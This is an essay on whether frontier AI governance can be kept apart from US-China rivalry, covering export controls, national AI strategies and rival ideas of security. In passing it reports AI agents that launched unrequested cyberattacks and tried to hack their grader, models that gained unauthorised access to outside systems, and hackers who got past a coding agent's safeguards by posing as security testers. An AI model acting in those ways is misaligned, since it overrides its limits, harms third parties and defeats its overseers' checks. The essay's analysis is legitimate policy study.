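# Whether AI Governance Can Be Kept Out of Great-Power Rivalry

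## How frontier AI became a matter of rivalry between states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Since about 2017 both governments have treated leadership in AI as part of their great-power rivalry, the sustained competition for power and influence between the strongest states. Governments, companies and researchers have meanwhile tried to agree on rules to keep the technology safe, but those rules can do little unless they cover developers in both countries.

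### What frontier AI is and who builds it

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing, translating, programming and operating a computer, whereas older AI systems served one function. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer makes such a model by feeding a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A training procedure gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between the network's units, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives governments something physical to control.

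*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions of frontier AI and concludes that none is generally accepted. The safety commitments adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul define a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Lawmakers have tended to use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study with contributors from several other countries, drops fixed thresholds and defines the frontier by capability, on the grounds that the boundary keeps moving.

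Few firms develop frontier AI. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) name the American models of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and the Chinese models of Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The two countries together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

American private investment in AI far exceeds Chinese private investment, but the two countries' models are much closer in performance. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding. Yet by March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese model by only 2.7 per cent in the performance rankings, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The gap looks wider on some tasks. In July 2026 British and American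 government testers published results from a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3, like several other prominent Chinese models, is open-weight, which means that anyone with enough computing power can download and run it, and the developer cannot recall it.

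Frontier AI is also dual-use: it has both civil and military value, often through the same ability. A model that can find software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case of each from 2025. In July, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine, that only attackers had known about, and it was fixed in time. In September, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers got it to cooperate by presenting the job as defensive security testing, which involves many of the same steps.

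AI has both civilian and military uses, so it is hard for a government to separate safe trade in it from unsafe trade. A restriction that slows a rival's army will probably slow its hospitals and factories too, and help with a civilian project may end up strengthening the army.

### What governance covers

AI governance is the body of rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Companies write some of these rules for themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built on capability thresholds, which require the company to apply stronger security and tighter release controls when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated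 such frameworks in 2025.

National and regional law can impose duties that companies cannot choose to drop. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as a systemic risk. Law can also change quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

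Export controls are national laws that limit selling or sharing technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and AI models. They are a form of governance because they determine who may have a dangerous capability, and they are also one of the main instruments of the rivalry between states.

International agreements on frontier AI have so far been largely declarations, such as the one governments issued at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The World Internet Conference study calls for more practical cooperation, which it terms "coordinated governance". Countries would work together to evaluate models, respond to incidents and verify each other's compliance with agreements. The study leaves out military uses, though it acknowledges their importance. Excluding them is one way to keep governance apart from rivalry, but the separation is limited because the same AI can have both civilian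 and military uses.

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a shared sentence in a communiqué to a shared laboratory, so Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) fixed three terms in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

- **Coordination** means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses without undertaking any joint work.
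- **Collaboration** means that parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes did when they tested a model together.
- **Cooperation** covers both.

Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars have not settled on how to use these terms. The distinction is still useful because rivals can coordinate without giving each other's engineers access to their facilities.

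How much rivals can cooperate depends partly on the kind of contest they are in. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as when two states dispute a strip of land. In a positive-sum contest, the total benefit can grow, so both sides may gain even while they compete over their shares, as trading partners do.

### National strategies from 2017 to 2025

In *How geopolitical tensions are shaping the future of AI*, Turobov (2024) traces the international rivalry over AI to the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of the London company DeepMind, and to China's announcement that it would lead the world in AI by 2030. China made that announcement in July 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In the plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus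 of international competition" and sets out to build a first-mover advantage for China. China was to keep step with the advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also provides for "civil-military integration", in which military and civilian researchers share results and resources.

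The State Council justified all this partly on the grounds that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China still lagged behind them in high-end chips and core algorithms. But China's official policy combined competition with governance from the start. In the same document, the State Council called for "safe, reliable, and controllable development", for the capacity to assess AI's security by 2025, and for China to take an active part in managing AI globally.

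American officials and defence firms read the plan mainly as a challenge. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, delivered its final report to the US government. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, and described $40 billion of federal research money as a modest down payment. They also considered the country vulnerable because a single plant, 110 miles of water away from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. They saw work that benefits humanity, such as discovering vaccines, as a positive-sum contest in which America should "race together with partners", but they argued that it must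 win the AI competition that intensifies its strategic competition with China.

The largest practical step came in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022), President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under the new policy any progress by a rival is a setback, whereas the old one let rivals advance as long as the United States advanced too.

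Three weeks later, on 7 October, the US Department of Commerce put the new principle into law. Under the rules, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed licences to send China certain advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to support production at certain Chinese factories. Officials would by default refuse licences for advanced chip factories owned by Chinese companies. The department's main reasons were military. It said China used such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. At a public briefing the next week, officials tied the rules to Sullivan's phrase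 about the largest possible lead, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) recorded. Because the same chips train civilian models, the controls affected all Chinese frontier AI.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls from chips to the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scheme that gave eighteen close allies preferential access, gave countries under arms embargo almost none, and capped imports of computing power for all other countries. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme in May, before its main obligations took effect.

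The new administration still treated AI as a race. On 23 July 2025 it released a plan titled "Winning the Race", as Ford (2025) reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by stating that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the introduction, which The Hill quoted, officials argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". On this view, the winner sets the standards, which are a central part of governance. Accordingly, the plan's diplomatic policies are to export American AI to allies, enforce the chip controls more strictly, and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan also addresses safety, through research into how models work internally and how to control them, and through government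 testing of frontier models for national security risks.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to models already in use. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, reportedly because someone had found a way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used of the two returned only on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

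Whether China is running the same race is less certain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which attributes part of the American story to industry lobbying, points out that China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the "AI+" initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people across most tasks. The initiative focuses on spreading AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population, and the government has made no concerted move to pool computing power for a single project. Published plans are imperfect evidence of what a government intends, and the 2017 targets were openly competitive. Still, two states can compete hard over AI without both believing that whoever finishes first takes everything, and that kind of competition leaves more room for common rules.

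Can governments keep the governance of frontier AI separate from their rivalry, so that they continue to work on shared dangers while competing over chips, markets and weapons? And does treating AI primarily as a matter of national security help cooperation, by making leaders take the dangers seriously, or hinder it, by making every exchange with a rival look like a loss?

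## The argument for keeping AI out of great-power rivalry

People who want AI kept out of great-power rivalry ask for different things. The most ambitious demand is exclusion, under which states would not compete over AI at all. A more modest demand is insulation, where governments go on competing but keep cooperating on certain AI matters, such as warning each other of accidents, however bad relations get. Under bounded rivalry, states compete over AI itself but within agreed limits, much as two nuclear powers may cap their arsenals and remain opponents. In a crisis over Taiwan, insulated talks on AI accidents would continue. Bounded rivals might break off all their talks but would still owe each other restraint, for example by keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

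### Who asks for what

Almost nobody argues for keeping AI entirely out of great-power rivalry. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig comes close in *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI*, an excerpt in The Star from a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. He urges governments to work together instead of retreating behind geopolitical rivalry, but he objects only to letting "fear or competition alone" decide the future of AI.

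Most academics and diplomats with a specific proposal want to insulate AI governance from great-power rivalry. Kettemann (2026) draws the clearest line in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*. He thinks states may reasonably insist on domestic control of critical infrastructure, sensitive data and national security uses, but sees little justification for splitting up safety research, technical standards or the governance of frontier models that pose systemic risks. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), backs a lighter arrangement in the GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a collective response. According to Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, members of the G20 group of major economies admit that they compete but have deliberately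 shielded AI governance from the tension.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants civilian AI insulated from great-power rivalry and military AI limited. In July 2026 he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In November he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and human control over any use of nuclear weapons. He does not expect the contest to end, but he wants it bounded. In 2024 he said that geopolitical competition over new technologies must not destabilise peace (UN Geneva, 2024).

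Chinese officials and state media also tend to favour bounded rivalry. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said in September 2026 that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Xie accepted that they would compete but wanted each side to keep catching up with the other, with no final winner. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) likewise asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without permanent confrontation.

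American officials have asked for less. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, described the purpose of the same talks much more broadly, as serving human progress and the common welfare, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Bessent's protocol is a narrow form of insulation because it covers only one danger, which comes from third parties, and does not address the race between the two countries.

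Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes more than Bessent does but is no more trusting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the United States need not lose its lead under the plan, which amounts to bounded rivalry with limits set to keep one side ahead.

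### The argument in four premises

Advocates rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most of them rely on some version of the following:

1. Some harms from frontier AI cross borders, whoever builds the system.
2. No state can prevent those harms alone.
3. Treating AI as a contest for power makes it less safe and obstructs joint measures.
4. Governments can separate joint measures against these harms from the contest for advantage.

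Therefore governments should keep the governance of these harms out of the contest.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the harms are grave enough to justify giving something up. The argument supports only insulation, because its premises give governments no reason to stop competing over market share, or even over weapons. A case for exclusion would need a much stronger argument. A case for bounded rivalry can do without the premise about separation, since arms control treaties limit the same weapons that states compete in.

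### Harms that cross borders

Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own. The agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither such a swarm nor a criminal who had downloaded an open-weight model would have any reason to stop at a national border.

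President Trump rejects the premise, at least in public. In September 2026 he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said their scenarios would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. But he also wanted guardrails. Some of the warnings concern things that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that month that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. OpenAI had just said that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Neither disclosure proves that a catastrophe is coming. A company may gain attention by stressing how powerful its product is, but publicity seems an unlikely reason to admit that its models broke into other people's computers.

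A better objection is that many harms from AI do not cross borders in a way that requires rivals to cooperate. In Geneva, Guterres spoke about discrimination, chatbots that harm children, and the electricity that data centres consume. A country can do a great deal about each of these through its own laws. The premise is therefore safest for AI systems that escape control, large cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. That list is much narrower than the UN's agenda, and advocates weaken their case when they treat the two as the same.

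### Whether one state could prevent them alone

The case for the second premise is that strict law in either the United States or China leaves the other country's models untouched. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) argues more generally that all humanity shares the risks and no country can resolve them alone. Guterres made a related point about standards, warning that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one".

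Believers in American leadership answer with the reasoning of the 2025 AI Action Plan, that whoever leads will set the standards and the rest will have to follow. In a post quoted by Transformer, Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. According to Greminger, Trump told reporters in July 2026 that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period". In Beijing, Bessent made a subtler argument, that the American lead makes agreement possible. The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026) reported him as saying that the two sides could discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) adds that Bessent thought this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk at all.

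The bolder version, in which the leader needs nobody's agreement, leaves unclear how the leader would control its own AI or enforce its standards on a rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The country that wins the race has the most capable system, and so the greatest danger of losing control of one. Xin Qiang, a scholar of American politics at Fudan University whom Chen interviewed, adds that winning would not free a country from shared risks. The leader can publish a standard, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that a rival's company has released. To enforce the standard, it would need either the rival's consent, which would make the measure a joint one, or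 enough coercion to risk a war.

These objections don't refute Bessent's subtler version of the argument, which is consistent with the premise. A lead may well help get a rival to agree to joint rules. Washington therefore has a reason to stay ahead while it negotiates, but Beijing has an equally good reason to catch up before it signs anything.

### Whether the contest makes AI less safe

The third premise contains two claims. The first is that a race discourages care, because safety testing takes time and each month of testing looks like a month given to the rival. The second is that rivalry makes agreement harder, because once leaders have described a country as an enemy, talking to it looks like weakness. Kettemann writes that in a climate of rivalry people easily treat cooperation as a concession and transparency as a risk. Guterres told the AI summit in India in February 2026 that technological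 rivalry was making cooperation harder, according to National Herald's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks* (2026).

Critics argue that portraying China as a threat makes agreement harder, even when the person doing so favours agreement. When Amodei published his call for a slower pace, he also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported Guo's reply that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper governance. A freelance policy adviser made much the same complaint in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), saying it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it at the negotiating table. The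 adviser cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study did not look at the leaders who make the decisions.

The obvious objection is that competition can make people more careful. Amodei built Anthropic on this idea, which he calls a "race to the top". If safety helps a company win customers, its competitors have to match it. Something similar may happen between countries. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern as the race speeds up. Military leaders also have good reasons to avoid weapons that might attack their own side.

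The most telling reply is that Amodei has changed his mind. He still wants a race to the top, but he now believes that voluntary investment in safety is not enough and that companies must coordinate on the pace of progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Competition rewards safety that buyers can see, such as a model not deleting files, much more than it rewards preventing a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers. A cautious general may likewise accept an otherwise unthinkable risk if they think the enemy is about to deploy.

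A second, stronger objection is that the hurry may come from companies competing for money, with the rivalry between states mostly an excuse. In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Gabbott in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that if there was a race, it was between American technology companies, which used the need to stay ahead of China to justify going too fast. If he is right, better relations with Beijing would remove the excuse but not the commercial pressure. Keeping AI out of great-power rivalry would then help less than its supporters hope, and domestic regulation would matter more.

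Rivalry does not rule out joint measures. Xie reported that during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments held their first AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) concludes that progress that year had gone better than expected, while the rivalry was growing. The claim that rivalry "obstructs" joint measures must therefore mean that it makes them harder, and evidence is needed to show how much harder.

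### Whether safety can be separated from advantage

The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because knowledge that makes AI safer often also makes it more capable. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably will do the same for military agents. A test of whether a model can break into a corporate network also gives a rival a good set of exercises for training a model to do it. Guterres said in Geneva that the UN's dialogue was about civilian AI but conceded that "AI does not respect that line".

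Verification is where AI governance is hardest to separate from great-power rivalry. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, including to companies' training processes, because otherwise nobody could confirm that a company was keeping its promises. An inspector with that access to a rival country's laboratory would see what the laboratory most wants to hide. If a government refused the inspector, outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting its secrets or breaking the agreement.

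Advocates can reply that AI governance can be partly separated from rivalry. A warning that an AI system has escaped reveals little about how its developer built it, and an agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons reveals nothing about any model. Turobov suggests another way to share less, which he calls functional equivalence. Governments would agree on what rules must achieve, and each country would choose its own methods. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found that all were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection. This is good evidence that very different institutions want similar things, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Most members of those bodies do not build frontier AI, and agreeing that algorithms should be accountable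 is a much smaller concession for a state than letting someone check its most advanced model.

Differences in values do not seem to be the main obstacle either. Gabbott describes a paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China argue that misunderstanding undermines trust more than fundamental disagreement does. For example, the former diplomat Fu Ying said that the goal in China's 2017 plan that so alarmed Western readers was only for China to be one global centre among others. Correcting a translation may reduce alarm, but sharing a hacking test would still be as risky as before.

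The measures easiest to separate from the rivalry, such as hotlines and statements of principle, mostly help after something has gone wrong or rule out things neither side wanted to do. Measures that might prevent the worst harms, such as limits on training that inspectors verify, directly affect who is ahead. The argument is strong for the first kind, but the second would require rivals to accept limits on the contest itself. That is bounded rivalry, which is much harder to negotiate.

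### Whether the plea is itself strategic

Critics of China's position argue that Beijing asks for cooperation because it would gain from looser chip controls, and China's own statements lend this some support. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control and should serve "common security" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In the same passage he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) describes a *People's Daily* commentary that called for countries to govern AI together and also attacked chip export controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing. In September the newspaper went further,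 presenting joint risk management as a way to create a "non-discriminatory development environment" (*AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

China also gains influence from AI governance. In *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, Stanciuc (2026) reads Xi's speech as a pitch to developing countries and notes that China had launched a rival AI body the day before. Xi's promises for the next five years were 5,000 training places, AI centres with regional organisations and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These may do a lot of good, but none of them places limits on Chinese AI developers.

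Foreign supporters of the argument are also open to some suspicion, because Kettemann's article appeared in *China Daily* and Lessig was speaking at a conference in Shanghai. This is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but Chinese state media and conference hosts choose which foreign professors to feature, so a reader who counts such articles will overestimate how many Western academics agree.

The charge applies equally in the other direction. American AI companies have used the race with China to seek contracts and resist regulation. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Xin is also suspicious of safety proposals, and warns against using governance to lock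 in existing advantages. Amodei's plan invites that suspicion because everybody would slow down and the United States would keep its lead.

The claim that botnets can cross borders is no less true because the speaker gains from making it, and anyone can check the first two premises without trusting either government. A claim is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Bessent wants America to stay ahead and so has reason to play down shared dangers. His agreement that both countries must keep powerful models away from criminals is therefore stronger evidence than a Chinese editorial saying the same.

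A government's promise to observe limits on AI deserves little trust if the government would gain by cheating and others cannot verify its compliance. Guterres repeated the demand for "credible and independent oversight" to the Security Council in November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That demand is a fair test of sincerity because such oversight would bind Chinese and American developers alike.

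Interest also matters when a government ties safety to something else it wants. Insulation means cooperating on AI accidents whatever happens to chip controls, so a government can accept the whole argument and keep all its controls. If Beijing makes looser controls a condition of safety cooperation, it is bargaining within the rivalry rather than asking for insulation. Washington is doing the same if it will discuss safety only while it stays ahead.

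## National security and shared security

Xi Jinping called in Shanghai for AI to serve "common security". American officials also cite security to defend their chip controls, but they mean something different by it. A government making security policy has to decide what to protect, from what, and by what means. Two governments that both put security first can decide so differently that they want incompatible things. Scholars call what a policy protects its "referent object", which may be a state, its people or humanity.

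### National security

National security means the protection of one state against threats, often from other states. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), Arnold Wolfers, a Swiss-born political scientist at Yale, complained that the phrase let people give an attractive name to whatever policy they already favoured. He defined security objectively as the "absence of threats to acquired values" and subjectively as the absence of fear that someone will attack those values, so a country can feel more or less secure than it is.

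Wolfers also treated security as a matter of degree. A country gives up something else it values, such as money or liberty, for each further degree of security, so even when it claims that national security requires a measure, it must still decide how much of that measure to take. More arms also do not always make a state safer. Its neighbours may see them as preparations for an attack and arm as well, a pattern that political scientists call the security dilemma.

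China officially counts its political system among the things national security protects. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen began with the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", by which he meant hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours cheaply. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. American officials fear the same leap, so the two governments could discuss hacking, but they could hardly cooperate against rumours because American law protects some of the speech Chen wants to suppress.

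American officials often include leadership itself among the values they want to protect. On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that defends civilian infrastructure (CISA) issued a joint statement on AI and cybersecurity. They wrote that American leadership was essential to prosperity and to the security of the country's digital infrastructure. If leadership is a value in itself, any Chinese progress is a threat by definition, whereas if it is only a means of protecting other values, one can ask whether it protects them.

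### The case for leading first

The fullest argument that leadership works is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argues that if computing power and algorithms kept improving at the pace of the previous few years, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. A company could then run a vast number of copies and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner compares the military effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He argues that superintelligence could open a gap that wide within years, and might even let the leader disable an opponent's nuclear forces.

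Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI, takes the danger of losing control seriously. He argues that a comfortable lead gives a country room to be cautious, because it can stop for some months to make its systems safe if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. He considers a safety treaty between near-equals fanciful, because either side could break it and gain a decisive advantage before the other reacted. So he wants the United States to guard its laboratories against Chinese spies, keep the main data centres at home or in allied democracies, and bring the last stage of development under government control. It could then offer other countries, including undemocratic ones, a share of the peaceful benefits in return for keeping to its rules.

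Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) under the name "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with every country that supported it. Eventually, its isolated opponents would do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei wants to protect democracy in many countries, which is a wider aim than the security of one state, but he would use the means of national security.

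Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, that bets on the growth he forecast, so he has a financial stake in part of the argument. Amodei has since added limits to his position. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that democracies should not use AI to defend themselves in ways that would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose, such as mass surveillance of their own citizens. When he proposed pacing the frontier later that year, he also gave up the idea that democracies should scale as fast as they can.

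The argument that a lead provides a safety margin is a good one, and anyone who prefers cooperation has to answer it. Its weakness is that the leader must at some point slow down and use that margin. The reasons for wanting a two-year lead are also reasons not to give up six months of it, and neither essay includes a mechanism that would force the leader to stop. The lead may also be too small to allow a pause, since the best Chinese models have come close in general performance, though not in hacking. Both plans also depend on China not interfering, but a Chinese government that believed Aschenbrenner would have strong reason to sabotage American data centres before the offer arrived.

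### Common security and its neighbours

The Palme Commission, an independent group led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, drew the opposite conclusion from a comparable fear. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and from countries outside it, and included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, an adviser to the Soviet leadership. In *Common Security* (1982), the commission argued that neither superpower could defend itself against the other's missiles, so each depended for its survival on the other's restraint and on the other's officers and computers not making a mistake. In Palme's words, states must achieve "security not against the adversary but together with him".

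Common security does not require adversaries to trust or like each other. The commission held that every state has a right to security and that none can gain it through military superiority. It also held that governments should avoid linking arms talks to their other political quarrels, which amounts to insulation.

The idea carries over to AI only if the vulnerability is mutual. Both superpowers would have lost a nuclear war. Aschenbrenner thinks that one country can escape its vulnerability by reaching superintelligence first, and if he is right, Palme's reasoning fails for that country. If the leading country could lose control of its own system, as Bauschard fears, the reasoning holds. Much of the disagreement between security-first writers and their critics stems from their different estimates of how likely that loss of control is.

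"Shared security" is used here as an umbrella term for the view that rivals can be safe only together. Common security is the clearest form of this view, but several other ideas have confusingly similar names.

| Notion | What it protects | From what | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | One state and its core values | Mainly other states, also criminals and accidents | Arms, intelligence, alliances, export controls |
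| Common security | Adversaries, together | A disaster that neither can prevent alone | Restraint that the adversaries agree on |
| Collective security | Every member of an organisation | An attack by one member on another | A promise by all to act against the attacker |
| Cooperative security | All participating states | Preparations for a large attack | Inspections, notifications and limits on forces |
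| Human security | Individual people | Hunger, disease and repression as well as violence | Development, aid and rights |
| Indivisible security | In principle every state, in practice often the one invoking it | A rival's gains at its expense | Objections to alliances, deployments and sanctions |
| Existential security | Humanity | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation | Exceptional measures on a global scale |

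Collective security is the principle behind the League of Nations and the UN Charter. It applies only when there is an aggressor, so it offers little help against an AI system that escapes by accident. Cooperative security dates from the end of the Cold War, when Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner set it out in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (1992). They wanted states to regulate their forces so openly that nobody could assemble the means for a surprise attack. Cooperative security suits partners better than enemies, whereas Palme's commission assumed that states were enemies. The United Nations Development Programme popularised human security in its *Human Development Report* of 1994. Of these concepts, only human security routinely counts a person's own government among the possible threats.

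The term "indivisible security" needs the most care because it sounds so much like Palme's "common security". It goes back to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In the Charter for European Security, signed in Istanbul in 1999, the United States, Russia and the other participating states promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. They also affirmed each state's freedom to choose its alliances. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its diplomats cited the promise to support their demand that NATO stop expanding, but gave much less weight to the freedom to choose alliances. Two months after the invasion, Xi launched the Global Security Initiative, which included indivisible security.

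Palme's commission asked adversaries to limit themselves, whereas governments that invoke indivisible security have mostly sought limits on other states. China does have a case about chips, since Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is hard to read as anything other than security at another state's expense. But a government that applies the principle only to the other side is using it as a bargaining position. Xi's appeals to "common security" therefore raise the question of which limits he would accept on Chinese developers.

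### Speaking for humanity

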